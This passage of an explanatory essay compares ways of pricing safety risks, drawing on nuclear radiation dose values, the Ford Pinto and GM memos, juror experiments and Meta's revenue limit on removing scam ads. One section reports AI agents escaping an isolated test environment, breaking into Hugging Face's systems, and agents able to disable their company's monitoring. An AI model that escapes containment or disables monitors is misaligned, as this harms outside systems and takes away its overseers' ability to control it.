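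Ten person-rem corresponds to 0.0058 expected deaths, so the shield has about a 1 in 170 chance of saving a life, and the plant would pay about $6.9 million per expected death prevented. At the NRC's low value of $2,600, the shield fails again. An analyst who follows the NRC's guidance would report this so that the decision-maker knows how much the result depends on the price.

### Who uses a price for dose

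*The values and the uses of the reference monetary value of the man.sievert* (Andresz et al., 2020) reports a 2017 survey by the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), an international network that collects data on workers' doses. In the survey, 176 of the 220 reactors covered had a money value for dose. The true share may be lower, because only 14 of the 44 operators contacted replied directly, and regional centres supplied the data for many other plants. Regulators mostly leave the matter to operators. Of the 18 regulators that replied, only the British, Czech and Slovak ones used or recommended a value.

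Operators typically apply the price one to ten times a year, to large projects such as installing a filtration system, decontaminating pipes or putting up permanent shielding. The radiation protection department is the main user and sometimes the only one. Plants also go ahead with some projects that cost more than the price would justify. Nothing in the survey resembles Reinertsen's story of Boeing designers who could spend $300 to save a pound of weight without asking permission. Nuclear plants show that an organisation can price a risk of death and use the price for decades, but they are weaker evidence that it can then let the people doing the work make the decision.

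Under the ICRP's method, planners compare each increase in cost with the price of the dose it would avoid, as the coding team did with its confirmation prompt and second model. Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's reactors, adopted a set of money values for radiation dose in 1992 and updated it in 2002. EDF was considering another update when it prompted the 2017 survey, and ISOE lists a 2021 presentation of EDF's new system.

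Among operators with a single value, the price of a man-millisievert ranged from €446 to €5,000, with a median of €1,200. A man-millisievert is a tenth of a person-rem, so the median is €12,000 per person-rem, more than twice the NRC's figure. Some of the spread comes from how operators calculated their values. Many first did so in the 1990s from the economic output lost when a worker dies, which usually gives a lower figure than asking people what they will pay for safety.

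The NRC attributes operators' higher values largely to the labour costs that arise when skilled workers reach the dose limit, so the values don't show that operators care more about health than the NRC does. A welder who reaches the annual limit can do no more radiation work that year, and the plant may have few other people with the same skill. Part of an operator's figure is therefore the shadow price of the dose limit, which is what the plant loses when a scarce worker has to stop. An AI developer would have no such reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers.

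Fukushima Daiichi, the only Japanese plant to use a money value for dose, adopted one in 2015, when its operator had to prioritize extensive radiation work after the 2011 accident. Eight American plants reported in the survey that they had stopped using theirs on their lawyers' advice.

### Unequal doses

Collective dose treats 10 rem to one worker as equal to 0.01 rem to each of 1,000 people, so a plant can reduce its total by exposing a few people heavily. Suppose one welder could finish a repair alone and receive 2 rem. If four welders share the job, the handovers take extra time and each receives 0.6 rem, or 2.4 rem in all. At a flat $5,200 per rem, the dose costs $10,400 with one welder and $12,480 with four, so the plant sends one. If the price doubles for anyone who receives more than 1 rem, the single welder's dose costs $20,800 and the plant shares the work.

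About half of the operators that answered directly and use a price set higher values for higher exposures, usually in two or three steps. CEPN, the French research centre that ran the survey, developed a model for setting such values that accounts for fairness and how people perceive risk. Some European operators have used it. Health effects alone can't justify the increase, because the NRC and the ICRP assume that each extra rem adds the same chance of cancer whoever receives it. The drawback is that planners have to predict each worker's dose, which is harder than predicting the total.

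Exelon, an American operator, varies the price by plant instead. Its plants in the best quarter of an industry ranking for radiation protection used €1,780 per man-millisievert, and those in the worst quarter used €7,120. Exelon therefore has to consider more expensive protection at plants where workers receive higher radiation doses.

Even a rising price would permit a very large dose if the saving were large enough. At $5,200 per person-rem, giving one worker 20 rem counts as a loss of $104,000, so the price alone would justify that dose if it saved the plant $1 million. The 5-rem limit normally rules this out. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks and is a poor guide to large ones. The NRC forbids its staff to use the price for any dose that could kill someone quickly.

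The limit is justified separately from the price. When the NRC revised its rules in 1991, it set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries without radiation. Members of the public, who receive no wage for the risk, have a limit 50 times lower. The price therefore applies only to doses that regulators already consider tolerable, and a plant may not exceed the limit to save money.

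### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British law can require a safeguard even when it costs more than the benefit it brings. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed in a roadway collapse, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must adopt a safeguard unless the employer can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The court did not set a ratio. At the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor in eastern England, the Health and Safety Executive suggested that spending up to three times the benefit could be reasonable to protect workers. For the public, it suggested a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones. With a factor of three, a plant would have to buy the $40,000 shield even at the old price of $2,000 per person-rem, because the shield costs only twice the $20,000 value of the dose it avoids.

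A fixed factor of three has the same effect as tripling the price. But the British factor can rise with the risk, and it gives some protection against inflated cost estimates, because a small exaggeration usually isn't enough to avoid a safeguard. The test can't correct a bad value for life, though. Britain's official figure for preventing a death was £1.83 million in 2016, and it came from a survey of 167 people about 20 years earlier. The British operator in the ISOE survey used no money value. It judged its protection partly against good practice elsewhere, which it said left more flexibility.

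### Is the price too high for small doses?

The NRC bases its price on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Studies of atomic bomb survivors and other groups support this model at high doses. At low doses, any extra cancers are hard to detect among the ordinary ones. If 100,000 people each received one rem, 58 of them would die of cancer as a result, by the NRC's figure. But about 20,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by more than 100. If very small doses are harmless, a plant that pays $5,200 per person-rem to avoid them is wasting money.

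The NRC considered this objection in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, and kept the linear model. It found no consensus on a safe dose and no better model ready for use. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the annual limit for workers. Keeping a price on low doses makes sense without good evidence that they are harmless, although the right figure could be well below $5,200.

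The same proposal would abolish ALARA. The NRC argues that operators have often kept reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to telling drivers on a 55-mile-an-hour road to go as slowly as is reasonably achievable. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) describes a replacement in which fixed doses would trigger set protective measures, operators would not have to analyse projected public doses below 25 millirem a year, and guidance would give $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost.

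Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American watchdog group, replied in Fortune that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. Lyman is right about the rule as written, but the NRC's complaint about how it works in practice is plausible. The agency has had an official figure since 1975, yet operators' own values vary widely and generally exceed it. Operators risked a penalty if they spent too little but lost only money if they spent too much. Staff can use a published price to decide when to stop spending on safety only if inspectors accept it as a reason for stopping.

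Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that additional exposure is a cost of the proposed rule, not a benefit. In its summary of costs and benefits, the NRC estimates that the rule would save industry about $9.5 million a year, but it gives no figure for added dose. At the NRC's own price of $5,200 per person-rem, the savings would outweigh the harm only if the rule added less than about 1,800 person-rem a year.

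### No dosimeter for AI

A nuclear worker wears a dosimeter, which records the radiation dose. Planners can predict the dose from a job by measuring the radiation in a room and multiplying by the time the work will take. An AI developer has no comparable instrument for most serious harms. It can measure how often test attacks get past a filter, but the results don't add up the way doses from different jobs do. Nobody can combine a 2% failure rate on questions about weapons with a 3% failure rate on questions about fraud into a total amount of harm.

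AI developers also have no equivalent of 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. To estimate one for dangerous advice, researchers would need to know how many people seek it, how many get help from the model that they could not have found elsewhere, and how many of those go on to hurt someone. Radiation researchers have had decades of health records for people whose doses they could measure or reconstruct, and they still disagree about the effects of small doses. An AI developer could already use the value of a statistical life, as the economist Charles Jones has done for catastrophic AI risk, but it could not use $9 million per death to price a safeguard without an estimate of how many deaths the safeguard would prevent.

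## The Ford Pinto memo: a written price as evidence in court

On their lawyers' advice, eight of the American nuclear plants in the ISOE survey had stopped using a money value for radiation dose. American lawyers have been wary of such figures since the 1970s, when a Ford document that valued a death at $200,000 became public during a scandal over the Pinto. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind.

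Two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973. They compared the cost of a design change that would reduce fuel leaks with the value of the deaths, injuries and damage it would prevent.

| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
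| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The change cost 2.8 times as much as the harm it would prevent, so it failed the test. It would have passed if Ford had valued a death at about $690,000 or more and kept the other figures the same.

Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that $200,000 was far too low. It is close to what courts awarded a victim's family, mostly for lost income, and values based on lost income are usually low, as the nuclear operators' early figures were. By 2013 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices. Americans were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the change would probably still have been worth its cost.

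### The memo and the legend

*Pinto Madness* (1977), the Mother Jones article that made the memo famous, said Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because of an internal cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life. In the version most people now remember, Ford worked out that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the popular account of the memo is wrong in almost every detail. Ford prepared the memo for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a rule on fuel leaks. The memo dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered American vehicles in general and did not consider what Ford might pay in lawsuits.

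The memo's contents and date support Schwartz. The heading on the figures reprinted in Mother Jones (1977) named the rollover test. The 12.5 million vehicles can't all have been Pintos, because Ford was making only about half a million Pintos a year. Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, so a 1973 memo can't explain where it put the fuel tank.

Viscusi states that Ford took the $200,000 from court awards, but Schwartz, like Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022), attributes it to the regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA is the more likely source, because it had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972 and Ford had good reason to use the agency's own number in a submission to it. Most of that figure was also lost income, so Viscusi's objection to its size still holds.

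### What Ford was punished for

In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car travelling at about 30 miles an hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) records that the jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure.

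Viscusi, citing Schwartz, writes that the memo was used in court to portray Ford as callous. But according to Schwartz, the trial judge refused to admit it as support for punitive damages. The appeal court relied on other evidence to explain what Ford's managers knew. Ford's crash tests had shown the tank leaking at 21 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money.

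The court also relied on exhibit 125, a report that Ford engineers presented to senior managers in April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit the fuel tanks of all Ford cars with a protective cover or lining, at $4 to $8 each. The delay would save $20.9 million. The court had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Grimshaw, so its account may be too harsh on Ford. As the court describes it, exhibit 125 gave the cost of the safeguard but did not put a price on burn injuries. Leaving out a value for life did not protect Ford, and may have looked worse than including a low one, because the only figure given for the delay was the money saved.

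Juries did see other carmakers' prices. At General Motors (GM), engineer Edward Ivey calculated in a 1973 memo that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth $2.20 per new car, again at $200,000 a death. The memo was central to a 1999 trial over a Chevrolet Malibu fire that severely burned six people. The plaintiffs said that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 a car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror complained that to GM "we're just like numbers". Viscusi calculates that at $7 million a death, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 a car, so GM's calculation would have favored moving the tank if it had used a better price.

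Viscusi lists ten punitive awards of at least $100 million against American carmakers and finds that a risk analysis featured prominently in five. Judges reduced or overturned several of these jury awards. The list can't show how often a risk analysis helped a company, because those cases don't end in large awards.

### Do jurors punish the analysis itself?

Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), tested this on 489 Americans eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a vehicle, but had decided not to. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each participant saw one version of the story, then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much. Viscusi (2002) reported a follow-up in which another 206 people read two further versions.

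| What the carmaker did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued a death at $800,000, the compensation award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued a death at $3 million, NHTSA's figure | No fewer | $10 million |
| Ignored an engineer's analysis | 89% | $3 million |
| Made an analysis and explained its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

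The redesign cost $4 million per death prevented, so it failed the test at both prices. A carmaker that followed the regulator's method still faced a median award ten times as high as one that made no analysis, and using the higher value of life led to higher damages. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the company's figure as a starting point and thought that if a company already valued a death at $3 million, they had to award well above that to make it spend more on safety.

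The experiment is better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. The participants answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another, and a judge may reduce their award. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accuses the wider programme of mock-jury research, including Viscusi's, of error and overreaching. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because Exxon had paid for part of it.

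Researchers also disagree about the cause of the result. Viscusi partly blames hindsight bias, the tendency to see an accident as more predictable once it has happened. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun doubts this and finds the result unsurprising after the outcry over the Pinto. MacCoun also repeats the story that Ford rejected an $11 change to the Pinto because of its cost-benefit analysis. This repetition shows how far the legend had spread among people who study juries.

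### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers another explanation. People treat some values, such as human life, as sacred, and are offended when anyone weighs them against money. Tetlock calls such a comparison a taboo trade-off. People judge a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, quite differently, and he calls that a tragic trade-off.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one version, the administrator could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. In another, two sick boys needed a transplant and the administrator could save only one. Some participants read that the administrator found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that it took a great deal of thought.

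People thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time over which of two boys to save, but worse of one who deliberated for a long time between paying for a boy's transplant and keeping the money. They thought worse of the second administrator even if the transplant was eventually paid for, because they expected a good person not to need to think about it. They most harshly judged an administrator who thought for a long time and then kept the money.

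A written cost-benefit analysis proves that a company thought about a danger at length, so it can make the company look worse than one that never considered the danger. Tetlock's distinction may also explain why one version of Viscusi's story produced a lower award than the versions with other analyses. Participants in that version learned that similar studies had led to stronger doors and better stability, and that the carmaker had chosen other changes that might save more lives at less cost. Those details make the choice look more like a trade-off between some lives and others than one between lives and money.

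### Why companies leave the price unwritten

Given all this, a lawyer might reasonably advise a company to write nothing down. GM later went far in that direction with a confidential memo that told staff to avoid words and phrases such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast" in reports. Viscusi suspects that GM's experience in court encouraged this caution, but acknowledges that nobody has established the link.

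GM still made trade-offs between safety and money, although Viscusi found no sign that it had put a value on the lives at stake. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014, by which time it attributed 13 deaths to the switch. If GM had expected 13 deaths, its decision implied that preventing one was worth less than $7.7 million. At the government's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. By early 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. With that count, the implied price falls below $2 million per life.

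The best argument for writing a price down is that companies that refuse to name a figure still accept some risks and pay to remove others, but nobody can check whether their decisions are consistent or whether the implied value is indefensibly low. This argument is less persuasive to an executive whose main concern is the next lawsuit, because most of the benefits go to people who will never know that the company protected them.

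Using an official value did not help in Viscusi's experiment, but it might still offer some protection because judges may respond differently from jurors. In a case about a seat-belt part, a Texas appeals court overturned punitive damages against Ford because the part was consistent with ones that NHTSA had found acceptable. A company that could show which safety measures its price had led it to buy would also have a better case to put to the jury than Ford had with exhibit 125.

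Viscusi proposes changing the law so that if a company's analysis followed federal procedures and used the Department of Transportation's value of life, the company could present it in its own defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a safeguard and the company left it out anyway. A company could still underestimate deaths to make a safeguard appear not to be worth its cost. Viscusi also suggests that companies could file their analyses with the regulator for approval, which would make this harder.

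A company might instead send its analyses through its lawyers, since American courts generally protect confidential legal advice. That could work for a single study of a fuel tank, but not for a posted price, because thousands of employees have to know the figure to use it, and widely shared documents can leak, as Meta's documents about scam advertisements did.

### California's case against OpenAI

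AI developers now face similar legal risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

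The International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes California's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighed the social value of testing unsafely. No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared.

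California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. Bonta has cited 80 known incidents, and if the court counted each as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But the court could count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could cost far more.

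The reported allegations rely heavily on what OpenAI wrote or disclosed, but they don't mention a written price for safety. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited an OpenAI report that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring, and a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also includes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out.

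If an OpenAI team had written in June that better isolation for its tests would cost $20 million and prevent $5 million of harm, California could have quoted this after July as proof that OpenAI knew about the danger and decided to save the money. If OpenAI had bought a cheaper safeguard because of the analysis, it could have quoted the same document as evidence of care. Both sides could use the document because California, in its nuisance claim, already asks the court to weigh harm against the value of testing. Staying silent would also be risky, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency that hides the extent of its violations.

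Federal investigators are asking for documents too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its staff.

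Viscusi's proposal would do little for AI developers now. It depends on an official method for valuing the harm, and while the Department of Transportation publishes a value for a death, no agency publishes one for an escaped agent or a leaked conversation. It also deals with negligence, whereas the FTC and part of California's suit address deception. If a developer promises the public it will never trade safety for profit, then tells its staff that each deletion of customer data counts as $50,000, investigators could quote the contradiction. The developer could avoid this problem by stating publicly which harms it does and does not price.

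## Meta's revenue limit on removing scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also put a figure on a trade-off between safety and money, but its figure capped the revenue staff could give up to prevent harm. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vets suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in November 2025 from leaked internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints that article and later ones in the series.

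### The figures and Meta's reply

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud. They estimated that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year. The $7 billion is the better measure of fraud, because the $16 billion also covers things like illegal casinos and banned medical products.

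Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. At exactly 95%, bans remove 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser, so the threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. Meta charges likely scammers below the threshold higher rates instead of banning them. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders were flagged more than 500 times.

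The 0.15% limit was about $135 million of Meta's $90 billion revenue in those six months. The manager in charge urged caution and noted that the limit included revenue from legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. Stone said the 10.1% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, which Stone declined to give. According to Stone, Meta had made the estimate to justify investing in enforcement, and then made those investments. Stone added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was "not a hard limit".

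Stone's reply confirms that the figure existed and disputes only how strictly it applied. Meta's own targets partly support him. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, which is more than 18 times the 0.15% limit. Meta would have had to relax the limit unless honest advertisers bought most of the freed space or its other revenue grew quickly. But the manager told staff about "specific revenue guardrails", so the team probably treated the limit as binding unless someone senior told it otherwise. Fortune (2025) describes the limit as the most revenue Meta was willing to forgo, but that article relies on Reuters and adds no independent evidence.

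### An allowance for the cost of safety

A Meta team could remove advertisers without defending each decision to the advertising business until it used up its allowance of lost revenue. It then had to stop, or ask for permission to continue, however many scams remained. Google's error budget is also an allowance, but it has the opposite effect, because a team that uses it up has to pause new features rather than safety work.

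The allowance was small compared with the problem. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that it considered a higher legal risk. If blocking a dollar's worth of these advertisements cost Meta a dollar, it could have removed less than 4% of them with $135 million.

In the second half of 2024, a team working on Chinese advertisers cut banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China, which was $18.4 billion that year. That cut is worth about $900 million every six months, nearly seven times the later limit. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. An internal document linked the pause in the team's work to a "follow-up" from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

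In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 advertising accounts in China that had bought $28 million of prohibited advertisements in a month. At that rate the accounts would spend $168 million in six months, so closing them all could have used up more than the whole allowance. The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that colleagues in charge of advertising growth wouldn't object. Staff who need the sales side's agreement to remove a tenth of the prohibited spending are not really making the decision locally. However, Reuters does not report that the 0.15% limit caused the team's decision, and Stone said that the numbers weren't final.

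### The same scams under a price on harm

If Meta had put a price on harm, staff would have known to continue as long as each further step was worth its cost. Suppose a platform can take four steps against scams over the next six months.

| Step | Revenue lost | Users' losses prevented | Cost per dollar of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban advertisers at least 95% likely to be scammers | $50 million | $500 million | $0.10 |
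| Ban those 80% to 95% likely | $50 million | $250 million | $0.20 |
| Check the identity of new advertisers | $100 million | $200 million | $0.50 |
| Ban those 60% to 80% likely | $100 million | $50 million | $2.00 |

With an allowance of $100 million, staff take the first two steps and prevent $750 million of losses. With a posted price of $1 for every dollar that users lose, they also check identities, which prevents another $200 million of losses for $100 million. They stop before the fourth step, having spent $200 million to prevent $950 million of losses. The team with the allowance skips the identity checks, which cost 50 cents per dollar saved, so it values a user's dollar at less than 50 cents, although nobody chose that figure.

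The difference grows if the amount of fraud doubles. Each step then prevents twice as much loss but also costs twice as much revenue, because scammers are buying more advertisements. The $100 million allowance now covers only the first step, so staff with the allowance have to give up the second and prevent $1 billion of losses. Staff who use the price still take the first three steps and prevent $1.9 billion.

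An allowance can also be too large. At the original level of fraud, a $300 million allowance would pay for all four steps, including the last, which costs twice as much as it saves.

With an allowance, a company knows in advance how much enforcement can cost. This mattered to Meta, where a 2025 document discussed the risk that a sudden loss of scam revenue would upset its business projections. With a price, the cost depends on how much fraud there is. A company could manage this by requiring senior managers to decide, once the cost passes some amount, whether to leave the remaining harm in place.

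An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, for example by limiting its filters to blocking 1% of requests. If attempts at misuse doubled, the filters would have to let more of them through to stay within the limit.

### Users' losses and Meta's fines

As Reuters describes the documents, Meta counted the cost of leaving scams up as the cost to itself. It expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion. In a document from November 2024, Meta compared the $3.5 billion it earned every six months with the likely cost of any regulatory settlement, and concluded that the revenue was almost certainly larger. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

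This comparison leaves out the external harm to people who lost money to the scams. Meta's staff knew these losses were large. In May 2025, its safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. According to an estimate in another document, Meta could lose up to $9.3 billion if new rules in Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. That is more than nine times the fines it expected, although the two estimates may cover different countries and periods.

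A posted price based only on the company's own losses would be too low here, as it was for deleted customer data. Suppose the platform in the example expects to pay 15 cents in fines for every dollar that users lose, and posts that as its price. Staff would take the first step, which costs 10 cents per dollar of loss prevented, but not the second, which costs 20 cents, so they would do less than they did with the $100 million allowance.

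A company that sets such a price also has to decide whether to count lost scam revenue as a cost. Boeing used up materials and labour when it paid more for a lighter bracket, whereas much of what Meta gives up by banning a fraudster is money that the fraudster took, or hoped to take, from its users. If the platform counted only lost revenue from honest advertisers, and they accounted for 30% of the spending blocked in the fourth step, that step would cost $30 million and prevent $50 million of losses. It would pass unless the honest advertisers' own lost sales exceeded the remaining $20 million.

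### Taiwan's fine per advertisement

Taiwan's regulators in effect set a price on harm when they told Meta to verify the identity of all its advertisers there and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta verified the advertisers after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

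Meta had refused to verify all advertisers worldwide. It estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue, or roughly $7.9 billion a year at its 2024 revenue. Stone said verification was only one measure among many and worked best alongside others with more impact.

Taiwan's government reports that its stricter rules cut investment scam advertisements by 96%. The drop can't be attributed to verification alone, because Taiwan also built an AI system to scan advertisements and a website for reporting fraud. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%. Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of fines seems to have had more effect than the fines themselves.

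When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries. This moved some of the harm to those countries, as staff recognised it would. A company that put the same price on users' losses in every country would have had no reason to let this happen.

### Charging suspected scammers more

Businesses bid for advertising space on Meta's platforms in automatic auctions. In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers pay more than other bidders to win. In principle, this discourages scams as a pollution tax discourages pollution, without requiring proof against each advertiser. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

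But Meta keeps the penalty it charges suspected scammers. Suppose they buy 100 million views at $10 per thousand, for $1 million. With a 20% surcharge, they buy 90 million views and pay $1.08 million. If the price doubles, they buy only 30 million and pay $600,000. The higher charge protects users much better but earns Meta $480,000 less than the surcharge. With a posted price inside the company, every remaining scam would count as a loss to the team responsible, whereas with a penalty bid it counts as income.

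The charge also weakens Meta's reason to investigate, because a suspected scammer pays extra at 94% certainty but is banned at 95% and pays nothing. Meta found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It first charged the company more, and cut ties only later. The charge may also have the least effect on the most damaging scams, because a fraudster who takes $10,000 from each victim can afford higher rates than one who sells fake watches. Meta could remove much of this conflict of interest by paying the extra revenue to victims or by excluding it when judging its advertising managers' results.

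### Lawsuits and the European Commission

The revenue limit soon became evidence in lawsuits against Meta, as Ford's and GM's calculations had in lawsuits against them. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026. Its complaint cites both the 0.15% figure and the penalty bids (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Santa Clara County, California, sued in May. According to CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California alleging tech giant profited*, both complaints allege that the guardrails automatically held back anti-scam work if it was likely to cost too much revenue, which is a stronger claim than Reuters made. The county also alleges that scams on Meta's platforms cost Californians more than $2.5 billion in 2024.

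In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over the scams. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that the state wants Meta to compensate consumers, give up its profits from the advertisements, and pay penalties. If courts regularly took those profits away, scam revenue would no longer give companies a reason to leave scams up. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it ignores the full range of the company's work against scams. In CBS News' *Meta failed to protect social media users from scam ads, lawsuit alleges*, the company says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Those numbers show substantial effort, but they don't measure how many scams Meta could have removed but left up to protect revenue.

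Victims may find it hard to recover their losses from Meta, and losses that Meta doesn't have to repay stay out of its accounts. Section 230, an American law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation is contesting Meta's use of it, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million of investors' losses because federal securities law barred the claims. In August another judge dismissed a similar case but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to Price's *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again* (2026).

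The European Commission may have more effect. On December 3, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, Meta identified scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the finding and can still contest it.

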